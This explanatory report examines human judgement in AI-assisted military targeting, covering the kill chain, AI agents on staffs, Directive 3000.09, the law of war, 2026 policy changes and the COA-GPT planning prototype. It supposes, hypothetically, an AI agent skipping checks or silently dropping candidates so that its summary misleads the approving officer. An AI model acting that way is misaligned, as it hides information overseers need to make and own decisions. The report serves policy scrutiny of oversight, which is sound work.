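# Human judgement and oversight in AI-enabled battle management, from campaign planning to targeting decisions

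## From campaign plan to strike, and where AI agents enter

Battle management is the work of directing forces, sensors and weapons during fighting. For most of its history, officers have worked around a map, and later around screens, sorting incoming reports, matching aircraft or guns to targets and asking a superior for permission. Over the past decade, armed forces have added software to help. Some of it picks out vehicles in drone footage, some merges reports from many sensors into one picture (data fusion), and some suggests what to strike and with which weapon. The United States is now adding AI agents, which run on the same kind of large language model as commercial chatbots and can carry out tasks with many steps. US officials say that people will still make the decisions.

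That promise is hard to judge without knowing where decisions are made. A strike follows a long chain of decisions, most of them made by people far from any weapon. The easiest way to see the chain is to follow one operation from the start.

### An invented operation

In this fictional example, Tarsk has closed the channel between itself and the island state of Orrin by putting anti-ship missiles on mobile launchers along its coast. The US president orders a joint force, drawn from several military services, to reopen the channel to shipping. A vice admiral commands the force, with component commanders for air, land and sea under her.

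Her staff begins with mission analysis. They work out what the order requires, what limits apply, what Tarsk can do and what nobody yet knows. From this the admiral writes her commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and desired end state, so that subordinates can act sensibly when the plan no longer fits. The staff then develops courses of action, which are options for achieving the mission. One has aircraft hunt the launchers. Another leaves most of the launchers alone, destroys the radars that supply their targeting data and escorts ships through while the launchers can't locate targets. A third lands marines on the headland. Officers test each option against a colleague playing the enemy and compare the results. The admiral chooses to attack the radars, mostly because the launchers are hidden in fishing towns.

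Planning like this can take months or longer in peacetime, and days in a crisis. Even at this distance from any particular strike, the admiral has just settled much of who will be in danger. Radar crews will be on the target list, while most launcher crews and their neighbours will not.

### Deliberate targeting

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US manual for joint targeting, divides what follows into six phases. The Joint Chiefs have since revised it, but the current edition requires a military login. The U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026) reports that the service updated its targeting manual on 1 May 2026 to match the revision, with 50 revised definitions and new requirements on reducing civilian harm. Nothing in that summary suggests that the order of the phases changed.

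In the first phase, the admiral issues her objectives and guidance on which targets matter most, what counts as adequate identification, and who may approve what. In the second, analysts study the coastal radars as a system. They identify the antennas, generators and relay towers whose loss would blind the launchers, and build a folder on each. The components then put these targets forward for approval, a step called target nomination. The third phase matches weapons to targets and estimates the effects, including the likely harm to civilians. In the fourth, the admiral approves, rejects or amends the prioritised list, unless she has delegated this, and the component commanders assign forces. In the fifth, units plan and fly their missions. The last phase, assessment, checks whether the weapon hit, whether the radar stopped working, and whether the launchers are blind.

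Military lawyers advise throughout. Some targets need approval from above the admiral. For example, if one relay tower stands beside a hospital and the expected harm exceeds the threshold for the region, the case goes to the Secretary of War or the President. In guidance written before language models arrived, the Joint Chiefs also rule out settling such a case on the casualty estimate alone, or by any purely numeric process.

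The manual sets no fixed length for the cycle, and the phases overlap. The regular schedule comes from the air tasking order, which lists the missions for one 24-hour period and which US air staffs customarily start building about three days ahead. Much of the work is done far earlier, because the combatant commands (the regional US headquarters) keep databases of possible targets in peacetime, for plans they may never use. By the time a radar appears on a day's target list, people in several offices have normally worked on it for days, and sometimes for years.

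### Dynamic targeting and the kill chain

All of that is deliberate targeting, which produces targets planned in advance. Dynamic targeting handles those that turn up during operations, too late for the plan. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* cautions against treating this as a distinction between fixed and moving targets. In its example, a land commander wants a bridge destroyed at a set hour to trap the enemy, but the enemy arrives early and is about to cross. The bridge then requires dynamic targeting because there is less time to strike it.

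Some targets fall between deliberate and dynamic targeting. The admiral's staff knows that the launchers exist and has planned what to do about one that threatens a convoy, but doesn't know where it is. The Joint Chiefs class this as an on-call target, which staffs plan for deliberately but normally strike dynamically. The admiral has also declared such launchers time-sensitive, which only the joint force commander can do. This means she will pull aircraft off other jobs to hit one and has accepted more risk in doing so.

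On the fourth day, a drone spots a long vehicle beside a fish-packing shed, with a convoy due in the channel within the hour. This sighting begins the kill chain, the steps from detecting a possible target to striking it and assessing the result. In US doctrine, the six steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

| Step | What happens | Who decides | Invented clock |
|---|---|---|---|
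| Find | The drone's camera picks up the vehicle | The intelligence watch team, on whether it merits a closer look | 0–3 min |
| Fix | A second sensor gives a precise location; analysts estimate how long the vehicle will stay | Analysts, who identify it as a launcher | 3–12 min |
| Track | The drone keeps the vehicle in view until the strike is over | Sensor managers, who take the drone off another task | 12 min onward |
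| Target | Staff check the vehicle against the admiral's guidance, the law of war, the rules of engagement and the no-strike list, estimate civilian harm and propose a weapon | The officer who holds the admiral's delegated authority to approve | 12–27 min |
| Engage | Controllers pass the order to an aircraft; the crew and controllers watch for any change that bears on the strike | The crew and the controllers, who can still call it off | 27–35 min |
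| Assess | Analysts look for a hit and make a first estimate of the damage | Intelligence staff report; operations staff decide whether to strike again | 35–50 min |

The minutes are made up. Real strikes take anywhere from a few minutes, when one aircraft both finds the target and carries the weapon, to many hours of watching. But the division of labour and the steps that take the most time are realistic. According to the Joint Chiefs, the find, fix, track and assess steps rely on sensors, while the target and engage steps require more labour and decisions. They warn that the target step in particular can be slow because it must satisfy so many requirements.

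In the table, analysts make the positive identification in the fix step, before the approving officer has the case. The officer who approves the strike at minute 27 therefore relies on a judgement that somebody else made at minute 12. She can question it if she has a reason and enough time. Italy insisted on the same placement for dynamic targeting in a reservation to NATO's doctrine (2016), whose chain has an extra step for exploiting what a strike reveals.

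She also has less information. The Joint Chiefs apply the same general standard of diligence to both kinds of targeting, but concede that staffs may not describe a dynamic target in the same detail before the strike. Diligence matters because, as the Joint Chiefs warn in bold type in another targeting manual, careless target development can in extreme cases do the United States and its allies strategic damage. Aftergood (2016) highlighted this warning in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*.

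Doctrine has long dealt with the shortage of time by having people make decisions in advance, when they have longer to think. The Joint Chiefs call advance coordination and decision-making the key to hitting time-sensitive targets. By the time the drone sees the vehicle, the admiral has already said how important a launcher is as a target, how much risk she will accept and who may approve a strike.

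### Classifiers, workflows and agents

Most military AI so far is decision-support software, which informs or recommends but does not itself release a weapon. These systems differ widely, as the launcher example shows.

An image classifier takes a frame from the drone and returns a label with a score, such as "missile launcher, 0.87". It does only this, the same way each time. It has no access to the no-strike list and takes no further steps.

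A fixed workflow runs several steps in an order set by a programmer. For example, if the score exceeds 0.8, the software fetches the latest satellite image, compares the location with the no-strike list, fills in a form and sends it to the duty officer. Someone reading the code can tell beforehand which checks will run, and a tester can try every branch.

An AI agent, as the term is used here, is a system built on a large language model that plans steps, uses tools and acts on the results with little prompting. For example, a staff member might ask it to find launchers that could threaten the afternoon convoy and prepare options. The model produces a first step, perhaps querying the classifier's detections, and uses the result to produce the next. It might request another image, look up which aircraft have fuel, drop two candidates as implausible and summarise the remaining one. If it is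 run again on the same afternoon, it may take different steps.

This flexibility is the whole attraction, because staff work rarely follows a script. It also changes what a reviewer has to check. With a classifier the worry is a wrong label. An agent can have every label right and still mislead, because it skipped a check, or because one of the two candidates it dropped was the real launcher. Nobody can read off from a procedure which checks took place. Somebody has to look at the record of that particular run. (Vendors do use the word "agent" for products that are really fixed workflows, and plenty of systems are mixtures, so the label on the box settles little.)

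Three further terms describe the person's role. With a human *in* the loop, nothing happens until a person initiates or approves it. With a human *on* the loop, the system acts unless a supervising person stops it. With the human *out* of the loop, the system acts and nobody can stop it. The officer who approves the launcher strike is in the loop. A frigate escorting the convoy may run its missile defences on automatic, with the crew on the loop. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, retired Air Force Lt. Col. Dean Korsak gives the landmine as an example of the third case, since it cannot tell friend from foe and is hard to recall once laid.

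People tend to apply labels such as "in the loop" to whole systems, which hides how human oversight can differ from step to step. An officer can decide whether to approve a strike after an agent has chosen, without human review, which of four hundred detections she sees.

Army Cyber Command is sorting its tasks in this way, one by one. In MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*, its commander, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, says his staff watches agents at work and asks of each task whether the agent may do it alone or a human should check it. He says that everything has a human in the loop for now, but that the command is gradually expanding the agents' autonomy as they prove themselves. These agents defend and attack computer networks, so the case differs from that of the fish-packing shed, but the same question would apply there.

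### Where AI works on the sequence now

The fullest test so far is the 2026 war on Iran. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) reports that US forces struck more than 13,000 targets and used AI tools to synthesise intelligence, help prioritise targets and build strike packages, the sets of aircraft and weapons for a mission. In the admiral's operation, that would put AI in the mission analysis and in the second and fourth phases of the targeting cycle. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) says the gain in speed comes at the find and fix steps of the kill chain, before anyone authorises a strike. Much of this work runs through the Maven Smart System, Palantir's map-based platform. The US military uses it in every combatant command, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration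 With Focus on Maven* (2026).

Agents are a newer development. The Foreign Policy article, from April, treats them as still to come. By late June, Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, had reported on a tool that would be used in the target step, where staffs develop options for a strike. He noted continuing worries about the power and governance of such software.

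That leaves the decision to engage, which US leaders say will stay with people. Retired Lt. Gen. David Deptula, who planned the coalition's air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI supporting the kill chain and AI controlling it. That distinction is fair at the last step but less clear earlier in the chain. Software that ranks targets supports the people who choose among them, but if nobody ever looks below the top twenty, its role is hard to distinguish from control.

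### The January 2026 strategy

The push for AI agents comes from the Artificial Intelligence Strategy of the Department of War (2026), a six-page memorandum dated 9 January 2026. The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. In the memorandum, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth orders the armed forces to become "AI-first" and launches seven projects to set the pace. One of them, Agent Network, is to develop and try out AI agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", which covers the entire sequence above, from the admiral's first staff meeting to the aircraft over the shed.

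Every project had six months to produce a first demonstration with real users, and reports its progress monthly. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a law firm's guide for contractors, covers the strategy alongside two companion memoranda issued the same day, one of which reorganises the department's data so that agents can access it. The office in charge has since changed its name to the Super Intelligence Office. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* attributes this to a presidential order requiring federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so "SI" in recent US documents usually means AI.

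In the memorandum, Hegseth tells the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He does not define alignment, which in AI research refers to whether a system pursues what its makers and users intend. He wants the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and he lists testing and certification policies among the possible "blockers" to remove. The measures he orders for the projects include deployment speed, operational cycle time, usage and effect on the mission. The public text does not specify who approves a strike or how long that person should have. Other rules deal with human judgement, chiefly Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons.

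The document conflates how quickly the department adopts new software with how quickly a staff gets from detection to decision. Most of the passage on speed concerns adoption. An argument for faster adoption is not necessarily an argument for faster decisions, because a force could adopt the best tools at once and use them to give its officers more time.

### The case for speed

Still, the case for deciding faster is a strong one, and it does not depend on anybody being reckless.

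Deciding to wait can put other people at risk. If the officer takes an extra half hour to be sure about the vehicle in the convoy, and it is a launcher, it may fire, kill sailors and drive off. The next chance to strike it may come when it is parked somewhere worse, perhaps next to a school. The Joint Chiefs tell commanders to weigh the danger of not engaging a time-sensitive target alongside the risk to civilians and friendly forces.

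Suppose the launcher does fire. Because of the Earth's curve, a ship's radar 25 metres above the water cannot detect a missile flying at 5 metres until it is about 30 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, the missile covers that distance in 100 seconds. That is too little time for any staff process, so the ship will be hit unless people have decided beforehand what its defences may do.

The enemy's speed matters too. If Tarsk's staff needs ten minutes to move its launchers and the admiral's staff needs forty to find them, even her good decisions will be based on outdated positions. Retired Lt. Gen. Ross Coffman told Task & Purpose that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran are working to replace humans with AI in such decisions, and gave the example of a gun that fires automatically when its sensor detects movement. The article offers little evidence beyond his word, but the argument depends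 only on the opponent being faster.

The best argument for using AI here is that it could make targeting more careful, rather than faster. Retired Gen. Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his forces often left a lot of information "on the floor" because they lacked the analysts to process it. That information could include a report that a building had changed hands or that families had moved in. A machine that processed everything could find such a report. If it also did two hours of sorting in a minute, the officer who has to approve the strike could use the time saved to consider the decision.

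Time saved by AI allows longer review only if someone chooses to use it that way, and a commander can use it to strike more targets instead. In a sworn declaration that Task & Purpose confirmed as authentic, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said that the military had used AI to deploy over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 distinct targets in Iran within 96 hours. That is about one target every three minutes, day and night. Reviewers could have had more than three minutes per target, because many people work in parallel and some of the target folders may have been years old. The figure shows the volume of strikes, but not how the campaign's speed affected review time, the time a person has to examine one recommendation before deciding.

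### What makes a decision someone's own

Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, an essay from the US National Defense University, argue that AI systems now filter what commanders see and so shape which options look feasible. On their account, commanders judge what the system has prioritised rather than the situation itself. They offer this as an opinion, without data, and an obvious objection is that commanders have always relied on information filtered by their staff.

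The reply is correct but incomplete. The admiral knows that her major overrates radars and hates bad weather, and she can ask him what he left out. It is far less clear whether she can know and question an agent this well when the department wants to replace its underlying model within weeks of each new release.

Suppose that by minute 27 an AI agent has chosen the vehicle, gathered the images, run all or most of the checks, proposed the weapon and written the summary on the approving officer's screen. She reads the summary and approves the strike. A human was in the loop, and every official statement that people make the final decision is true, but it is still unclear whether the decision was hers.

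Whether a decision is a person's own depends on what they know, what they have time to do and what they can change. In her case, it depends on whether she knew that the identification was based on one blurred frame, had time to ask for another, and could have said no with the convoy already in the channel.

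## What the rules require of human judgement

No single rule specifies how much the officer at minute 27 must know, or how long she must have, before she approves the strike. Her position depends on a Pentagon directive on weapons, the law of war, targeting doctrine, acts of Congress, international declarations and, since early 2026, a dispute over a supplier's contract. Of these, the directive comes up most often in public debate.

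### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) mainly requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" by the people who command and operate them. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the original directive in 2012, and the department reissued it in January 2023. In a department article, an official calls the new version "a clarification, not a major change".

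That duty falls on designers, who must make judgement possible. A separate paragraph requires the people who authorise, direct or operate the weapon to act with "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. The department sets no minimum review time and does not specify a point in the kill chain at which a person must act.

The word "appropriate" is deliberately vague. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls the word flexible, because the right level of judgement can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon. According to the briefing, human judgement over the use of force means broader involvement in how, when, where and why people use a weapon, rather than manual control of it.

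Suppose the admiral sends ten armed drones over an empty stretch of Tarsk's coast for three hours, with permission to attack only missile launchers. They destroy two, and nobody approves either strike individually. On the briefing's account, this could be enough human judgement, because the admiral judged the place, the period and the type of target. Anyone who thinks a human must judge each target will say that nobody exercised any judgement. The directive's wording is compatible with the admiral's view.

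The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target.

| Class | What the weapon does | In the Tarsk operation | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected | A missile that homes in on the launcher after the officer picks it | No |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Selects and engages targets itself, while an operator can step in and stop it | A frigate's missile defences on automatic | Not for defending bases, crewed platforms or deployed drones against incoming objects; otherwise yes |
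| Other autonomous | Selects and engages targets with no further action by an operator | The ten drones over the coast | Yes, unless it uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects |

In a senior review, three officials must approve the weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before units receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs are among the three both times. The officials check, among other things, that the design allows appropriate human judgement, that the weapon will operate only within the time and area its commander intends, and that lawyers have reviewed it. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms or intended targets requires a new review. The deputy secretary can waive the whole process when there is an urgent military need.

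The United States requires two rounds of signatures for the most autonomous weapons, but it does not require a human in the loop. The Congressional Research Service says that, contrary to some news reports, US policy does not prohibit such weapons. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) reads the directive as not currently authorising any offensive fully autonomous weapon, though it acknowledges that the department has never said so directly. The two readings are compatible, because an approval process exists but there is no public evidence that an offensive fully autonomous weapon has completed it.

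There are decent reasons for the rule not to require human approval. A frigate with 100 seconds' warning can't wait for permission to fire. A weapon that needs permission for each shot is useless once the enemy jams its radio link. The US government has also argued, in another 2018 paper, that automated identification and engagement can hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. These arguments are strongest at sea, where there are few homes to mistake for targets, and much weaker in a fishing town.

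The boundary between the classes is less clear than it looks in the table. A "specific target group" can be a particular formation of tanks, but not tanks in general. In a hypothetical case from Just Security, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered for cover by the time the swarm arrives. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still engaging a group that an operator selected. The directive sets no limit on how long a selection remains valid.

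A weapon's intended use matters as well as its capability. Under the directive, a weapon can skip senior review as semi-autonomous only if its owners do not intend it to work autonomously in any mode. Just Security reports that the defence company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final call on each engagement.

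### The software that picks the target

The directive does not apply to autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". It also exempts unarmed platforms, such as the drone that spotted the vehicle by the shed, and cyberspace capabilities. The cyberspace exemption covers much of what Army Cyber Command does with its agents.

The missile that destroys that vehicle is semi-autonomous because an operator selected its target. The department must therefore test it against realistic enemy countermeasures, give its crew displays that a trained operator can readily understand, and use technology that the relevant staff can audit. If an AI agent found the vehicle, ruled out two others and wrote the case for striking it, the missile would still be semi-autonomous, because the definition depends on whether an operator selected the target, regardless of how she came to select it.

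A lawyer could argue that the directive covers the agent anyway. The directive takes its definition of a weapon system from the department's dictionary, which counts a weapon's related equipment as part of the system. Software that feeds coordinates straight into a missile might qualify as related equipment. The argument is harder to make the further the software is from the weapon, and it would be strained for software that helped the admiral choose between attacking radars and landing marines.

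Such software is still subject to some policy. The department's 2020 AI principles call on staff to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" with any AI, and to be able to switch off a system that misbehaves. But principles are weaker than a review, and Directive 3000.09, at least, does not require anyone to approve the agent before it reaches the admiral's staff.

*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes treating the software kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. Just Security argues more cautiously that it is unclear where agents that plan and carry out several steps fall in the current definitions, and that the individual weapon may not be the main location of autonomy in future.

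It is hard to decide where any such extension should stop. Weather forecasts also influence strikes, and three senior officials can't review every forecast. A workable rule would have to apply only to software that recommends a use of force or narrows what a decision-maker sees, with stricter checks the more she depends on it.

### What the law of war adds

Software outside the directive is still subject to the law of war, which covers the whole attack. Its main duties appear in the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977). Neither the United States nor Israel has ratified the protocol, but both accept its core rules as customary law.

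The rule of distinction requires attackers to target only fighters and military objectives. The rule of proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The duty to take precautions is the most relevant of the three to software. It requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, to choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that they were wrong.

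The protocol places these precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". In the Tarsk operation, those people include the admiral, her planners and the officer who approves the strike, and the aircrew share the duty to call it off. The duties bind states and people, not software, and the Pentagon's law of war manual says the same about weapons. If an agent does the planning, its output doesn't count as anyone's precaution until a person has reasonable grounds to rely on it.

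How much the officer must check depends on what is "feasible", meaning practicable in the circumstances at the time. She may lawfully check less when a convoy is an hour away than when the target is a radar station on a list compiled last year. Lawyers also assess her decision on the information reasonably available to her when she made it, not on what emerged later. If the summary on her screen was clear and she had no reason to doubt it, she may have met her duty even if the vehicle turns out to be a refrigerated lorry.

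For AI, the law is least settled on what information counts as available and how to treat time pressure. If an AI agent's records hold a blurred frame that an officer never saw, it is unclear whether that frame was available to her. And if her headquarters chose to process four hundred detections in one morning, someone must decide whether the resulting rush counts as a circumstance of war or as a failure of precaution by the people who set the pace. The second answer is better because it puts the duty on those who could have allowed more time.

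### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The Joint Chiefs approved the current revision of their targeting manual in April 2026 without announcing it. The manual is behind a military login, but Bloomberg reviewed it in a June 2026 report that NDTV republished. In the revision, the Joint Chiefs added a chapter on the future of targeting. They describe present practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating actions, and foresee a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". They write that the speed of war and enemies' progress may require "completely autonomous systems".

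In the terms used here, that is a move from in the loop to on the loop. A chapter about the future doesn't authorise anything by itself, and the size of the change depends largely on which actions the Joint Chiefs mean. An agent initiates an action whether it redirects a drone for a second look at the shed or orders the strike. The passages Bloomberg quotes don't distinguish between the two.

Under the same manual, forces "must exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". An appendix on the history of automation in targeting warns that automation does not replace human thinking. Commanders remain responsible for priorities, effects and timing, whatever tool they use. The Joint Chiefs also call for unambiguous ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI, but don't supply them.

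They also see benefits for accuracy, since software could corroborate reports by comparing them across several platforms. Targeting experts suggested to Bloomberg that an automated check against public maps might flag anomalies for a person to examine. Adding that check would not require a shift from human initiation to human monitoring.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. That statement and the manual can both be accurate, since the official was describing the present and the manual describes a possible future. But the official's assurance of a human in the loop covers only critical decisions, and the official did not say whether dropping a detection from a list counts as one.

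### The June memorandum and the missing update

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which required the Secretary of War to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. It also rescinded the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and the associated guidance.

Trump's memorandum requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, but does not use the phrase "human judgment". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A person on the loop could meet that definition. Commanders stay accountable, and the updated directive must ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command". This protects commanders' authority, but a commander can have full authority over a strike while knowing very little about it.

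The deadline worried Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and former Marine. In his letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, including incidents that begin with a targeting recommendation. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that he also asked about protections for the use of AI decision-support systems, which the current directive leaves out. He warned that the United States could lose access to foreign bases after an accident, and that an enemy might try to cause one by manipulating a hastily fielded system.

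The 90 days ran out on 3 September, and the 2023 directive still appeared to be the latest public version in early December. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes plans for a new four-star headquarters for drones and other unmanned systems, due to begin work by October 2027, and mentions no revision to the directive. That is weak evidence that the directive is unchanged, because the article is about the command and the department could have revised the directive without publishing it.

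An expert quoted by Small Wars Journal points out that the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise a directive without asking Congress.

### What Congress has required

So far, Congress has mainly asked to be kept informed. According to the Congressional Research Service, the defence authorization act for 2024 requires the secretary to notify the defence committees of any change to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days and explain why it was made. If Hegseth has updated the directive, the committees should therefore know, even if the public doesn't. The act for 2025 requires a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029.

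Section 1061 of the U.S. Congress' act for 2026, *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, also requires the secretary to report any waiver within 30 days and explain it. None of these provisions sets a level of human involvement.

The bills for 2027 go further, in different ways. The House Armed Services Committee's version would have the Pentagon extend its policy to AI that supports, recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions on the use of force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. That version names operational planning, target development, matching weapons to targets, and recommendations to engage, and would clearly cover the agent on the admiral's staff.

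Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute told the magazine that this would be a "big change". He argues for it on the grounds that conventional planning involves many people with different expertise, who check one another, while an AI system's reasoning is almost impossible to follow. Retired Lt. Gen. Bill Bender also favours oversight, but worries that Congress will be slow to loosen restrictions as the software improves.

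The Senate committee's bill would require human supervision, a way to intervene, manual fail-safes, and records of the data and logic behind target selection, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Commanders would have to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. The bill would also write the existing senior review into law, create a repository of failures and near misses, and forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It also urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

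The Senate's record-keeping rule might matter most for the officer at minute 27. Although it would not give her more time, it would let an investigator find out later that the identification rested on one blurred frame. Designers who know that somebody will read the record also have a reason to show her the frame before she decides.

Neither version is law. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reported that negotiators were still working on a common text in late November, so either set of provisions could change or be dropped.

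### Judgement or control

Outside the United States, the argument is often about the word "control". Campaigners and many governments want "meaningful human control". Article 36, the British group that popularised the phrase in 2013, argued that a person who presses a fire button because a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, does not have such control. The officer who merely reads the agent's summary would fail that test, even though a human was in the loop.

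American officials prefer the term "judgment" to "control", since a commander can exercise judgement over a weapon that she no longer controls, such as a missile in flight. They also fear that requiring control would rule out defences that work well. Their opponents reply that judgement can be so far removed from the strike that requiring it rules out almost nothing. Both objections are valid, and neither term specifies what a person must know or how much time they must have.

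In the UN talks on autonomous weapons, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, negotiators have worked on a compromise phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It includes both "judgement" and "control", while "context-appropriate" preserves the flexibility that the United States wants. The draft makes the phrase more concrete by tying it to limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of an operation. Those limits suit a drone over the coast better than an AI agent that drafts target lists.

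UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who calls lethal autonomous weapons "morally repugnant", wanted a binding treaty by 2026. Treaty talks had not produced one when Just Security reviewed them in July. The talks operate by consensus, so one state can block a text. The mandate of the group holding them ran to a review conference in November. Even if the conference agreed on a new protocol, it would bind only the states that ratified it.

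The REAIM summits on responsible military AI cover decision support as well as weapons, but produce only voluntary commitments. At the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a declaration affirming human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, but the United States and China did not.

British policy since 2022 has rejected weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". The Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI covers defence AI in general, including planning software, which the American directive leaves out. China has supported a ban on the use of fully autonomous weapons, but its definition of unacceptable weapons is narrow. One requirement is that nobody can stop the weapon once it starts, so a weapon with an off switch would fall outside the definition.

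### Limits by contract

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to set a limit through its terms of use. Its software was already running on the Pentagon's classified networks, and US forces used it in operations against Iran. The Pentagon wanted unrestricted access. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

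Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that autonomous weapons may prove critical to national defence, but that today's frontier models are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. A supplier is well placed to make that claim because it knows how its models fail.

The government argues that elected officials and commanders should decide because they, unlike a company, answer for the use of force. It also argues that if a force builds its planning around one model, the supplier must not be able to withdraw it during an operation. Trump's June memorandum addresses this concern by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of AI on which US forces depend. Agencies must also, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, with exceptions of up to a year.

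Both positions have merit. Amodei's evidence is about whether a model works well enough, which the Pentagon could settle by testing. The government is worried about interruptions to its supply, and it could guard against those without insisting that the supplier allow every use. A contract is a poor way to settle either issue, because it binds only one supplier and the parties can rewrite it in private.

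The department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued. In March 2026 a federal judge in California blocked the government's measures while the case continued, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation. The litigation concerns how the government treated the company, not how much autonomy a weapon should have.

The disputed use was also hypothetical. The Congressional Research Service notes that the department is not publicly known to have put Claude, or any other frontier model, inside an autonomous weapon. Anthropic's restriction applied to the weapon itself, much as Directive 3000.09 does. Under the company's terms, an agent could still have picked out the vehicle beside the shed and written the case for striking it, as long as an officer approved the strike.

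## Planning a campaign with AI-generated courses of action

Weeks before a drone spotted the vehicle beside the fish-packing shed, the admiral decided to attack Tarsk's radars rather than hunt its launchers. The rules on autonomous weapons barely cover decisions made this early. Language models seem well suited to helping with such decisions, because planning staffs spend much of their time reading and writing documents.

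### How COA-GPT drafts a plan

The clearest public example is an early one, a prototype from the US Army's research laboratory described in *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024). It drafts courses of action using two OpenAI models of the GPT-4 generation. The researchers did not train the models further. They put everything specific to the task into the prompt, the text a model receives before it answers.

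The prompt opens with standing instructions for the model to act as a commander's assistant, give every friendly unit one command, and explain why each plan is feasible, acceptable, suitable and distinct from the others. A few sentences of doctrine then name six forms of manoeuvre, such as envelopment and frontal attack, and the basic offensive and defensive tasks. An officer supplies the mission, a description of the terrain, and a list of every unit on both sides with its type and map coordinates. One version also takes a satellite image with the forces marked on it.

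In the test mission, 16 friendly units, mostly tanks, had to cross a river by any of four bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective in the far corner of the map. Within seconds the model returned a name for the plan, a short strategy and an order for each unit to attack towards a point or engage a particular enemy unit. The software draws the plan as arrows on a map, and an officer can type corrections in ordinary English to get a revised plan. Once she approves it, the software simulates it and reports the score and the losses.

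A staff normally war-games its options before the commander chooses one, whereas COA-GPT simulates a plan after approval. The technology does not require this order, and its designers say the method could fit any established workflow.

Goecks and Waytowich ran the simulation in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II. The game's built-in software controlled the enemy, whose ground units defended fixed positions at the crossings while an aircraft flew a set patrol. A plan earned 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit it destroyed, and lost 10 for each retreat over a bridge and each friendly unit lost. The researchers generated five plans with each version of the system and ran every plan ten times. To keep the comparison fair, they used the same two scripted corrections throughout. The first sent both friendly aircraft against the enemy aircraft. The second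 left one bridge to a scout unit and split the ground force between two enemy artillery positions.

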